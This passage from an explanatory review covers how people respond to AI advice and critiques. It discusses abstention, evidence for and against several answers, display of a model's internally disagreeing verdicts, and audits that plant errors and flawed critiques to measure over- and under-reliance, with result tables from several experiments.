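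The experiment shows that abstention can reduce discounting, but it didn't test whether abstention helps people reject bad advice, because each decision had two good options and the AI always recommended one of them. The AI was also silent at random, although people had read that it would advise when its input was likely to help. A real critic would try to withhold its weakest comments, which should raise the average quality of the rest. But people would lose any corrections it could have made while silent. This would probably hurt novices most, because they are less likely to find the errors themselves.

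### Evidence for and against

An AI can set out the evidence for and against several answers instead of recommending one. For a suspected bug, it might note that a function will crash on an empty file, but that the code calling it may already exclude empty files.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this approach with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on a mock social network and chose which legal provision each post violated. One third worked without AI, another third saw one highlighted provision with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions with none highlighted. Each person in the AI groups had one post where the AI was right and one where it was wrong. When wrong, the AI might, for example, favor the law against incitement to crime when the post violated the law against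 incitement to hatred.

| | One recommendation | Evidence for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The benefit when the AI was wrong is large. The loss when it was right could be due to chance, but a formal test could not rule out a loss of more than 5 points. If the loss is real and both differences hold elsewhere, showing evidence for and against would improve overall accuracy as long as the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. Above that, people would make fewer correct decisions overall and spend about half a minute longer on each decision.

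These results are more encouraging than most results for two-sided arguments, perhaps partly because the design removed the highlighted recommendation as well as adding arguments. When the AI was wrong, it still gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision, but people had to select that provision themselves. Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment also got its best results by showing quotations without a verdict. Sekwenz and colleagues did not test a highlighted recommendation with balanced arguments, so we can't tell from their experiment which change mattered.

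Showing people evidence for and against did not improve the written reasons they submitted with their reports. An organization that needs good explanations as well as correct decisions would have to support the explanations separately.

### Showing the AI's internal disagreement

An AI's conclusion may combine assessments that disagree, and showing the disagreement could warn people when to be careful. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones.

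| | Right advice followed, separate verdicts hidden | Right advice followed, separate verdicts shown | Wrong advice overridden, hidden | Wrong advice overridden, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cars | 69.8% | 74.7% | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Separate verdicts agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Separate verdicts disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing disagreement did not help people catch errors, and seeing agreement made them catch fewer. People trusted the AI more in general, which raised accuracy slightly because the AI was right 75% of the time. If their behavior changed in the same way but the AI were right less than about 55% of the time, the display would lower accuracy. The display also gives people two more verdicts to read for every car.

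The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its separate verdicts agreed. People didn't know this, and outside the experiment agreement may well be a sign of accuracy. But all the verdicts came from the same model, GPT-5.1, so they could easily share a mistake. Likewise, when a critic reports that five of its own runs found the same bug, all five could be wrong for the same reason.

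The paper suggests showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling people what the conflict implies about reliability. The experiment tested neither idea. The second would work only if disagreement predicts errors, which a developer can check on past cases before showing disagreements to anyone.

### Auditing with planted critiques

An organization can find out how its own staff respond to critiques by mixing test items into their work:

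| Test item | Right response | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error with a right critique | Accept the critique | Discounting |
| Correct work with a wrong critique | Reject the critique | Overweighting |
| Planted error with no critique | Find the error | Over-reliance on the critic's silence |
| Correct work with no critique | Leave it alone | Unnecessary changes that people make anyway |

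Some staff should judge the same items without the critic, to show how many errors people miss anyway.

The audit should report acceptance of right and wrong critiques separately. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, overall acceptance fell from 73% to about 64% when students had to give reasons, entirely because they accepted fewer flawed suggestions. Someone who saw only the overall figures might think the requirement had just made students more suspicious.

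Wrong critiques written for the audit may be easier to spot than the critic's real mistakes, so it is better to reuse critiques that the critic has raised and experts have confirmed are wrong. These planted critiques should also be rare, because people who meet many bad critiques will become warier than they are in normal work. But rarity makes the audit slow. Estimating the acceptance rate of wrong critiques to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 of them, and more if a few people judge most of the critiques. If planted critiques make up 2% of the workload, staff will have to process 5,000 critiques to reach 100.

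The test items must not do harm. A company should remove them before adding the labels to a training set, and it should test programmers on a copy of the code so that a planted bug can't reach users. A conference could run its test on reviews from a previous year.

*The extended hollowed mind* proposes measuring how often people correct planted errors, how long they spend checking, and the quality of the evidence they consult. Checking time and evidence quality help explain why someone missed an error. A labeler who accepts a wrong critique in five seconds may need a reason to slow down, while one who accepts it after ten minutes of research probably needs better evidence or a different assignment.

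The organization should repeat the audit whenever it changes the critic. A new model may raise fewer but more convincing false alarms, so staff who easily rejected the old model's false alarms could accept the new model's.
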